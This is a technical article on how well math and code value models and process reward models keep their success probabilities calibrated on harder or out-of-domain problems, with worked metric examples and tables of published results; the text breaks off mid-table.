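# Calibration of math and code value models on harder or out-of-domain problems

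## What value models predict and how their probabilities are checked

A value model estimates the probability that a language model's solution to a problem will be correct. Developers build value models mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check solutions afterwards and one language model, called the solver, can write dozens of different attempts at the same problem. The value model, often a second network and sometimes a small attachment to the solver, takes in an attempt and returns a score between 0 and 1. Developers can use these scores to keep the highest-scoring of N attempts (best-of-N selection), stop an attempt early if it is unlikely to succeed, or tell a user how far to trust an answer.

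A value model's scores can be wrong in two ways. They can all be too high or too low, as when solutions scored 0.8 succeed only half the time, or they can rank bad solutions above good ones. A model can have either fault without the other, and moving from school exercises to olympiad questions, or from Python to C++, may not affect both equally.

### What counts as right

In mathematics, the yes-or-no verdict usually comes from an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from the solution, puts it into a standard form, and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*). For code, the verdict comes from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) follows the common convention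 that a program is correct if it passes all its tests. Requiring an exact match with a reference program is too strict, because a program can differ from the reference and still work correctly (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*).

Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they recognise only 86 to 93 percent of the right ones, according to the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. A checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" where the reference is "1/2", and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also lists differences in units as a source of error. Unit tests, by contrast, tend to accept wrong programs. When researchers increased the number of tests in HumanEval, an older set of short Python exercises, by a factor of eighty, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 percent.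 Even a perfect checker of final answers would accept a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. A value model trained on the results of these checks therefore learns to predict whether a solution will pass, which is close to but not the same as whether it is correct.

### The success probability of an unfinished solution

Half a solution is neither right nor wrong yet. Solvers choose their words partly at random, so the same first half can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution accordingly. For a problem $q$ and the first $t$ steps $x_{1:t}$ of a solution,

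$$p = \Pr(\text{the solver eventually gives a correct answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}).$$

Before the first step, $p$ is the solver's accuracy on that problem. After the last step, the outcome is fixed, so $p$ is 0 or 1. If a value model gives a finished solution 0.7, that number reflects the model's uncertainty about an outcome that is already determined.

The definition has to name a solver because the probability of success depends on the solver as well as on the problem or partial solution. In experiments by Park and colleagues on the same 500 problems, the small model Llama-3.2-1B was right on 23 percent of single attempts, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was right on 80 percent.

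The probability $p$ can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated by sampling from the solver. Park and colleagues had the solver write eight solutions to each problem. They cut each solution after every step, had the solver continue eight times from each cut, and counted how many continuations ended in the correct answer. If six of the eight did, the estimate was 0.75. This takes a lot of compute, since eight solutions of ten steps each require 640 continuations for one problem, and each estimate is still rough. With $N$ continuations the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which is 0.18 for $p = 0.5$ and $N = 8$. On a hard problem where the true value is 0.05, all eight continuations will fail about two times in three, and the estimate will be zero.

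### Outcome reward models, process reward models and success probes

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a complete solution to a problem is right. The design goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who called their model a verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a solver briefly on school math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model on the labels. On new problems they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Their preferred version made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), so it also scored unfinished solutions.

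Training of this kind minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a solution with label $y$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and predicted probability $r$, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

This loss makes it reasonable to treat the output as a probability. If 70 percent of the solutions in a group that the model can't distinguish from one another are right, the average loss on them is lowest at $r = 0.7$. But this holds for the mix of problems and solutions in the training data, and the formula doesn't guarantee it for a different mix.

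A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, but the term covers two kinds of model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 human labels, which marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, to train a model to predict whether each step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used no human labels and instead sampled eight continuations from each step and judged the step by the answers they reached. Its PRM is therefore meant to estimate the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the work so far. These can differ when a solver recovers from a mistake or makes one after a correct start. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "value model" for predictors of eventual success, and *Unsupervised Process Reward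 Models* (2026) likewise reserves "PRM" for models of step correctness. In practice people read both kinds of output as success probabilities, and a broad definition of "value model" has to cover both.

The level of a PRM's scores depends a good deal on how its training labels are defined and how its step scores are combined. Wang and colleagues describe a soft label, the fraction of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any of them does. They trained on the hard label for convenience. If the solver succeeds from a given step a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1 - 0.75^8$, or 0.90, so a PRM that fitted its hard labels perfectly would output 0.90 where the success probability is 0.25. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. For ten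 steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95.

A success probe takes as input the solver's hidden state, the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token, rather than the text of the problem or solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split long chains of reasoning into stretches that each end in an intermediate answer, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each stretch, and labelled the answer right or wrong. They fitted a very small classifier on at most 1,000 training examples per dataset to output the probability that the answer is right. In many cases the classifier was just a weighted sum passed through a squashing function. For code, Campos and colleagues have the solver reread the problem and the candidate program, and fit their probe to the hidden state at the point where the solver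 is about to say whether the program is correct. Probes need almost no extra computation because the solver computes its hidden states anyway. However, a probe works only with the solver it was fitted to, since another model's hidden states have a different meaning and often a different length.

### Calibration and ranking

A value model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are right. Spiess and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. Ranking is the ability to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are.

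Three measures recur in the literature. Write $\hat p_i$ for the prediction on solution $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome, with $n$ solutions in all. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins of similar value and compares the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the share of right solutions $\bar y_b$, weighting each bin by the number of solutions $n_b$ in it:

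$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert .$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right solution has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong solutions, and ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat p_i > \hat p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\hat p_i = \hat p_j]\right).$$

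For both error measures lower is better. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose a value model scores ten solutions, four of them right:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The squared differences add up to 2.29, so the Brier score is 0.229. Ten predictions are too few for the usual ten bins, so this example uses two, one for the five highest scores and one for the five lowest. In the upper bin, the average score is 0.85 and 60 percent of the solutions are right, a gap of 0.25. In the lower bin, the average score is 0.50 and 20 percent are right, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is the mean of the two gaps, 0.275, and the value model is badly overconfident because its average score is well above the share of right solutions in both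 bins. For AUROC, there are 24 ways to pair a right solution with a wrong one, and the right one has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875 and the model ranks solutions well.

Subtracting 0.275 from every score lowers the ECE to 0.025. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Park and colleagues observe that best-of-N selection also needs only the order. The ECE can even reach zero without a value model, if every solution is given a score of 0.4, the base rate (the share of solutions that are right). All predictions then land in one bin whose average matches the outcome exactly.

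| Predictions | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.229 | 0.275 | 0.875 |
| Original scores minus 0.275 | 0.153 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 for every solution | 0.240 | 0 | 0.5 |

The constant therefore wins on ECE even though it doesn't help choose between solutions. The Brier score is more reliable because it responds to both faults, but it also depends on the base rate. Spiess and colleagues note that always predicting the base rate $p_r$ earns a Brier score of $p_r(1-p_r)$, which is 0.25 when half the solutions are right and under 0.05 when one in twenty is. A Brier score can therefore improve on harder problems merely because nearly all the solutions are wrong. Spiess and colleagues recommend the skill score, which is the fraction by which a predictor improves on the Brier score of the base-rate constant. It is about 0.05 for the original scores above and 0.36 after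 the subtraction.

Different studies may also compute Brier scores against different targets. When the true success probability is 0.5, even a perfect prediction scores 0.25 against single outcomes. Park and colleagues compare predictions with success rates over eight continuations, which are less noisy, so the same prediction would score about 0.03.

AUROC is also ambiguous when researchers pool solutions to many problems, as they often do, because a predictor that only recognises easy problems will do well on the pool. If every solution to a problem gets the same score, equal to the solver's accuracy on that problem, the pooled AUROC may be high while the AUROC among solutions to any one problem is exactly 0.5. Best-of-N selection depends on how solutions to the same problem are ranked, so Campos and colleagues examine that ranking separately.

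The level of the scores matters when someone acts on the number itself. Park and colleagues calculate that a solver whose attempts each succeed with probability $p$ needs $\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, rounded up, for at least one to be right with probability $C$. For $C = 0.99$, a success probability of 0.5 requires 7 attempts and one of 0.05 requires 90. If the value model predicts 0.5 when the true probability is 0.05, the solver stops after 7 attempts with a 30 percent chance of having found a right answer. Overestimates like this are to be expected, since the PRMs that Park and colleagues tested gave scores that were too high on competition problems.

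### The problem sets

The easiest of the usual math benchmarks is GSM8K, which has 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them. MATH is harder, with high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and many studies test on a 500-problem subset called MATH500. The AIME is an American invitational exam with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Strong high-school students typically get four to six right. OlympiadBench contains problems at the level of national and international olympiads. Omni-MATH also contains olympiad-level problems, but it covers a wider range of topics and includes a difficulty rating for each problem.

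That order follows the contests and does not always match how hard the problems are for solvers. For solvers with 7 billion parameters, the AIME is harder than OlympiadBench. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a Qwen2.5 mathematics model of this size, and at least one was right on 98.1 percent of GSM8K problems, 92.0 percent of MATH and 59.6 percent of OlympiadBench. Park and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the AIME. It solved only 9 percent of questions per attempt, and using a PRM to pick the best of 64 attempts raised that to 12 percent.

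None of this describes the best current models. GSM8K and MATH stopped distinguishing between them some time ago. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard was 98.13 percent in April 2026, after which the company retired the benchmark as saturated. Most research on value models uses much smaller open solvers, whose hidden states and training can be inspected, and "hard" in that research means hard for those solvers.

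The coding sets that matter most below are LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. LiveCodeBench takes problems from the programming-contest and interview sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and checks solutions against hidden tests. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard is also closed, and Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 90.52 percent in September 2026. BigCodeBench has practical tasks that require the program to call existing software libraries and interfaces. The two sets differ more in the kind of work than in difficulty. Solving a contest problem depends mainly on finding the right algorithm, while a library task can fail because the program passes one wrong argument to a plotting function.

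## Why a success probability can fail on new problems

Developers train a value model on one set of problems and often use it on another. Any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. Harder problems usually differ from the training problems in more than one way, and some of these differences make the scores too high or too low without changing their ranking.

### A new base rate

The most obvious change is that fewer solutions are right. A value model's score depends on the base rate in its training data as well as on the solution itself, and Bayes' theorem separates the two. Write $x$ for the problem and solution, $y$ for the outcome and $\pi$ for the base rate. Then

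$$\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid x)}{\Pr(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{\Pr(x\mid y=1)}{\Pr(x\mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right measures the evidence: how much more common such solutions are among right ones than among wrong ones. If it stays the same while the base rate changes to $\pi'$,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a value model is calibrated on a set where 80 percent of solutions are right, and it gives one solution 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The base rate alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25. On a set where 10 percent are right, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying by 2.25 gives 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. The value model still outputs 0.9 because its input doesn't include the new base rate.

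The correction divides the odds by 36, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.73 and a score of 0.5 to 0.03. It never changes the order of two scores, so AUROC stays the same as long as one correction fits the whole set. If some problems are much harder than others in ways the value model can't detect, each problem needs its own correction. These differences in difficulty worsen the ranking of solutions pooled across problems, but not the ranking of solutions to the same problem.

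*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applied this formula, which was already well known, to the outputs of neural networks. Its example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a model trained on it overestimates the probability of a disease that is rare in the population. The paper also shows how to estimate an unknown base rate from unlabelled data. The method corrects every prediction using a guessed base rate, takes the average corrected prediction as the next guess, and repeats. On artificial data with a base rate of 50 percent in training and 10 percent in the new data, it estimated the new rate at 14.7 percent.

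Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this kind of change label shift. They contrast it with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the outcome given the input does not. Their example of label shift is a pneumonia epidemic, when patients with pneumonia cough as often as before but a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia.

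The distinction matters because a value model's input includes the problem as well as the solution. If its training data included enough olympiad problems for it to learn low scores on them, a set with more such problems is only a covariate shift. The scores are already right, and the correction would count the difficulty twice, turning a correct 0.2 into less than 0.01. A change in the base rate causes errors only to the extent that the value model's scores don't reflect how hard a problem is for the solver.

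Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found that a value model's scores were too low on one set of problems and too high on another. They calibrated the model, which has about 27 billion parameters, on 1,024 labelled MATH answers, 36 percent of which were right, and then froze it. On training problems of mixed difficulty, where most answers from their small solver were right, the average score was 0.04 to 0.06 too low. On 1,758 problems that the solver mostly failed, the average score was 0.28 although only 17 percent of answers were right. The model still separated right answers from wrong ones well on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.89. A change in the base rate of right answers would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause, because the calibration answers came from four other solvers.

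### Evidence that means something else

The correction assumes the evidence is as strong as before, but it may be weaker on harder problems. A value model that can't check every step has to rely partly on how a solution reads. A solver that writes fluent, plausible steps usually gets easy problems right, but on hard problems it can write equally fluent steps and still miss the idea the problem requires.

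Suppose that on the easy set, 90 percent of right solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones are fluent. Fluency then multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, as in the example above. Suppose that on the hard set, 90 percent of right solutions are still fluent, but so are 80 percent of wrong ones. The factor drops to 1.125, and with a base rate of 10 percent, a fluent solution has a success probability of 0.11. The value model gives it 0.9, and the base-rate correction lowers that only to 0.2. Ranking also gets worse, since a value model that can only tell fluent solutions from the rest has an AUROC of 0.75 on the easy set and 0.55 on the hard one.

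Estimates of the base rate made without labels are also wrong when the evidence changes. Lipton and colleagues estimate the base rate by comparing the share of positive predictions on new data with the error rates on old data. In this example, 45 percent of the hard-set solutions would be fluent if right and wrong solutions were each fluent as often as before. But 81 percent are fluent, so the old error rates would imply that 82 percent of the solutions are right, when only 10 percent are.

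Process reward models (PRMs) miss more errors as problems get harder. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in solutions that people have labelled. The Math-Shepherd PRM found it in 32 percent of wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and 14 percent of wrong solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems. A stronger Qwen2.5 PRM fell from 72 to 55 percent. Both also wrongly flagged errors in a larger share of correct solutions. Length may explain part of the fall, since a longer solution has more steps to choose from.

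The base rate can't explain why high scores were less reliable on code in Agnihotri and Kapoor's results. Before calibration, 87 percent of the MATH answers that their model scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 36 percent of all answers in that set. In their set of short Python tasks, 60 percent of all answers were correct, so if a high score were equally strong evidence there, about 95 percent of high-scoring answers should have been correct, but only 74 percent were. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads a program without running it can't detect the unusual input that makes the program fail a hidden test.

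Earlier research on image classifiers found the same general pattern. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so the class proportions stayed the same and only the images changed. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, even for classifiers calibrated on undistorted images.

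Later work has tested more realistic changes but has not found a general remedy. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with changes such as a new hospital scanner or a different disease rate. They found that recent calibration methods designed for such changes were not necessarily better than simpler ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibrating a classifier after training can worsen its calibration under severe shift.

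### A different solver

Success depends on who finishes a partial solution, but as Park and colleagues point out, a PRM's input normally includes neither the solver nor the method of sampling from it. A PRM trained on sampled continuations therefore predicts success for the solver that wrote them. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split its error accordingly. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the success probability for the solver behind the training labels, and $q_2$ the success probability for the solver now in use. Then

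$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second remains even if the PRM is perfect. If a strong solver succeeds from some point 80 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, a PRM that predicts the strong solver's success rate exactly will overestimate the weak solver's by 50 percentage points.

Qiao and colleagues examined the two parts on mathematics problems with images. When they kept the solver the same, the PRM's errors centred on zero for problems from a familiar source and were much larger on a geometry set they left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter solver finished the solutions, scores were too high on average even on familiar problems, and the excess was larger on unfamiliar ones.

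If the weaker solver is worse at everything to a similar degree, the PRM's scores still rank partial solutions roughly correctly. If it handles algebra well and geometry badly, the ranking may be wrong, because the solver may succeed more often from an algebraic start than from a geometric one that the PRM scored higher. For a finished solution, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are equal because the outcome is already fixed, so a new solver can cause errors only by changing the base rate or what the evidence implies about correctness.

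*$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a value model a record of the solver's past attempts and their results, which the model uses to predict success on a new problem before the first step. In tests on three solvers during their training, its calibration error was lower than an ordinary value model's for two solvers and the same for the third. Because the record shows whether the solver is strong or weak, the model can reduce its training loss by predicting the solver's average success rate for every problem. Those predictions are right on average but don't distinguish easier problems from harder ones, so *$V_0$* adds a second loss that penalizes ranking the same solver's problems in the wrong order.

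### Noisy labels at low success rates

Training labels for partial solutions usually come from sampling continuations, and a few samples give little information about rare successes. If the true success probability is 0.02, eight continuations all fail with probability $0.98^8$, about 85 percent, and the label is 0. Otherwise the label is at least 0.125, more than six times the true value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen continuations per label, which would all fail 72 percent of the time at this success probability. A 95 percent chance of at least one success requires 149 continuations.

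This noise doesn't by itself bias the level of the predictions. The average fraction over many similar partial solutions is still 0.02, and a prediction of 0.02 minimizes cross-entropy loss. Li and colleagues describe the risk that a PRM fits the noise in individual labels. The noise does the most damage to the ranking of unpromising partial solutions. If two partial solutions have success probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, eight continuations from each will put the better one ahead only 51 percent of the time. The two will tie 42 percent of the time, and the worse one will come out ahead 7 percent of the time.

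Hard labels inflate success probabilities. With eight continuations per label, they turn a probability of 0.02 into 0.15. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a mathematical model of the labelling process to argue that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable.

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human judgements of whether each step was correct. The two agreed on 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on the solver that wrote the continuations, and the largest solvers did no better than small ones specialised in mathematics. Part of this disagreement arises because solvers sometimes correct a wrong step and go on to succeed. The positive label then correctly records that success, even though the step was wrong. When the researchers stopped counting continuations that explicitly corrected the step, agreement rose to between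 67 and 71 percent.

A correct step can also get a label of zero because the model that writes the continuations can't finish the solution, which is more likely on hard problems. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most mislabelling to such limits in that model. The zero may be an accurate estimate of that model's chance of success but far too low for a stronger model.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N selection may pick a good candidate or one that the value model overrates. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as the true value plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. In an example from MATH, a process reward model gave 0.85 to a step containing a calculation mistake and 0.76 to a correct alternative.

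Suppose one partial solution has a success probability of 0.5 and all the others have 0.1. The value model scores them correctly, except that it gives 0.9 to a random 5% of the 0.1 solutions.

| Number of poor candidates | Chance that at least one gets 0.9 | Average score of the chosen candidate | Its average success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
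| 50 | 92% | 0.87 | 0.13 |

With ten poor candidates, the ECE over all the scores is only 0.036, because the errors are rare, but the overestimate for the chosen candidate is 0.32. The value model also ranks the good candidate above a randomly chosen poor one 95 percent of the time, however many poor candidates there are. A value model can therefore have good calibration and ranking over all candidates but be badly wrong on the few scores that decide the choice. The error is already in the scores before selection, and selection would do no harm if 90 percent of the candidates scored 0.9 succeeded. The error does more harm on hard problems, because most candidates are poor and developers often sample more candidates.

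Search methods that choose among partial solutions repeat the selection at every step. In the model of Song and colleagues, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if an unfamiliar candidate appears at one step in five and causes a wrong choice half the time, ten steps produce one wrong choice on average. If each wrong choice lowers the success probability by at least 0.05, the expected loss over those ten steps is at least 0.05.

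Training a solver to maximise the scores is a stronger form of selection. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses the usual set-up, in which training multiplies the probability of a step with score $r$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the solver closer to its original behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a step by 0.2 makes it about seven times as likely relative to the alternatives. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a training run where the PRM's scores kept rising while the actual success rate peaked and then fell.

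### What each cause predicts

Researchers cannot tell what caused an overestimate from the overestimate alone. When they test a PRM on AIME problems with a small solver, the base rate of success is lower, the evidence may be weaker, and the solver may be less capable than the one used to produce the training labels. They can still distinguish these causes by looking at how the errors vary.

| Cause | Level of the scores | Ranking | What one should observe |
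|---|---|---|---|
| New base rate | Too high if fewer solutions are right, too low if more are | Intact if one correction fits all problems | Multiplying all the odds by one number restores calibration |
| Changed evidence | Usually too high on hard problems | Worse, even among solutions to one problem | High scores remain unreliable after a base-rate correction |
| Different solver | Too high for a weaker solver, too low for a stronger one | Worse if the solvers have different strengths | The error on the same partial solution changes with the solver that finishes it |
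| Noisy labels | Too high with hard labels, not biased with fractions | Worst among partial solutions that rarely succeed | More continuations per label improve the ranking of those partial solutions |
| Selection | Too high for chosen candidates | Unchanged over all candidates | The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and is smaller for randomly chosen ones |

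## Predicted success on competition mathematics

Process reward models (PRMs) overestimate success on AIME questions by a wide margin. The fullest measurements come from Park and colleagues, who compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, used as released, with success rates over eight continuations of each partial solution. Six small language models wrote the solutions to MATH500 and to the 60 AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. Two of them, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, are reasoning models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long reasoning of its much larger model R1.

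| Solver | Accuracy per attempt, MATH500 | Accuracy per attempt, AIME | ECE, MATH500 | ECE, AIME | Positive Brier, MATH500 | Positive Brier, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.4% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 2.7% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 9.3% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 8.9% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
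| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 14.1% | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Calibration error is higher on the AIME for five of the six solvers. For R1-Qwen-7B it rises by 0.40, to nearly five times as high. Sixty questions is a small sample, and partial solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, but the resulting noise is very unlikely to explain a rise that large.

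ECE doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. The positive Brier score does, because it counts only overestimates:

$$\text{positive Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\hat p_i-y_i,\,0)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the measured success rate. Comparing it with the ordinary Brier score gives the share of the squared error that comes from overestimates. On MATH500 this share is between 71 and 92 percent, depending on the solver, and on the AIME it is at least 97 percent for all six. Some of that increase is automatic, since a success rate near zero leaves hardly any room for an underestimate. The absolute size of the overestimates is more telling, and for R1-Qwen-7B the positive Brier score rises from 0.11 to 0.40.

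### Why the error falls for the weakest solver

The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, whose ECE falls from 0.28 on MATH500 to 0.24 on the AIME. When nearly all errors are overestimates, the ECE is close to the average score minus the average success rate, so adding the ECE to a solver's accuracy roughly gives the average score. This is about 0.50 on MATH500 and 0.24 on the AIME for Llama-3.2-1B, and about 0.87 and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM's average score therefore fell by similar amounts for the two solvers, about 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.22 for R1-Qwen-7B. But R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell by 0.61, while Llama-3.2-1B's could fall by only 0.22 before reaching zero. Llama-3.2-1B's lower ECE on the AIME is therefore not evidence that the PRM's scores reflected how unlikely this solver was to answer the questions correctly.

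Park and colleagues also report the average calibration error, which weights every bin equally, no matter how few scores it holds. By that measure, Llama-3.2-1B's error rises from 0.28 to 0.49. Most of its partial AIME solutions get low scores, which keeps the ECE down, but the few with high scores also fail.

The largest errors on the AIME are for the two reasoning models, although R1-Qwen-7B solves more of the questions than any other solver. A limit on solution length may contribute, because solvers that write long chains of reasoning are the most likely to reach it. When Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped their solvers at 3,072 tokens, the limit cut off more than 60 percent of the AIME answers from their two best solvers. A solution that is cut off counts as a failure even if every step in it is sound, and a PRM given only the steps can't predict the cutoff.

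### Whether the PRM was meant to predict success

Part of the measured error arguably does not reflect a flaw in the PRM, because Zhang and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to judge whether a step is correct, regardless of what the solver does afterwards. If a solver has a 10 percent chance of answering an AIME question after a correct first step, a perfect judge of steps still gives that step a score of 1, which is 0.9 too high when read as a success probability.

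The Qwen team's labeling method supports the objection. The team started with hard labels, which mark a step as correct if a Qwen solver succeeds in any of eight continuations from it. A larger language model then checked each solution step by step, and the team kept only the solutions where both methods put the first error in the same place. In one experiment this filter removed about 60 percent of the data. The team also trained a version on the fraction of continuations that succeeded, which is the right target for a model meant to predict the probability of success. With filtered data, that version was clearly worse than the hard-label version at finding wrong steps and at choosing the best of eight solutions. Developers who want a PRM for those purposes therefore have a reason not to train it on success rates.

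The mismatch is clearest before the solver has written anything, because an empty solution contains no mistakes. In one experiment, Park and colleagues used the uncorrected score for the question alone to set the number of attempts, aiming for a 99 percent chance of at least one right answer. The average was 1.25 attempts per AIME question. Since a single attempt is enough only if the score is at least 0.99, at least three quarters of the questions must have had a score that high. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, whose training labels depend only on whether continuations succeed, the average was 7.7 attempts. That corresponds to a score of roughly 0.45, which is still far above the success rate of any of the six solvers.

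Labels can also lower scores. The Qwen team's annotators found wrong steps in solutions with correct answers more often on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. A model that scores individual steps should give solutions with wrong steps low scores even when their final answers are correct. But solvers rarely reach the right answer on the AIME, so this effect can't offset much of the overestimate there.

Hard labels alone could explain the whole error for some solvers. R1-Qwen-7B succeeds on the AIME with a probability of about 0.14, which hard labels would turn into 0.70. That excess of 0.56 is larger than the measured error of 0.51. The same calculation gives an excess of 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, against a measured error of 0.28, and 0.03 for Llama-3.2-1B, against 0.24. These excesses are upper limits, because the average excess is smaller when some questions are easier than others. The errors for the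 Llama solvers must therefore also have another cause. One possible cause is that Qwen solvers wrote the continuations used for the labels, and they can often finish a solution that a small Llama model can't.

### Three PRMs on the same partial solutions

If miscalibration came only from the training target, a PRM trained on the success of continuations should stay calibrated on the AIME. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) measured the calibration error of three PRMs before any correction, using the dataset of partial solutions published by Park and colleagues. The three were the Qwen PRM, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval, which rates steps for redundancy as well as validity. Each cell of the table gives the ECE on MATH problems, then the ECE on the AIME.

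| Solver | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd | ReasonEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44, 0.57 | 0.34, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39, 0.62 | 0.25, 0.37 | 0.36, 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.28, 0.68 | 0.13, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.17, 0.56 | 0.03, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.59 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.21, 0.77 | 0.12, 0.22 | 0.19, 0.77 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.19, 0.77 | 0.14, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.77 |

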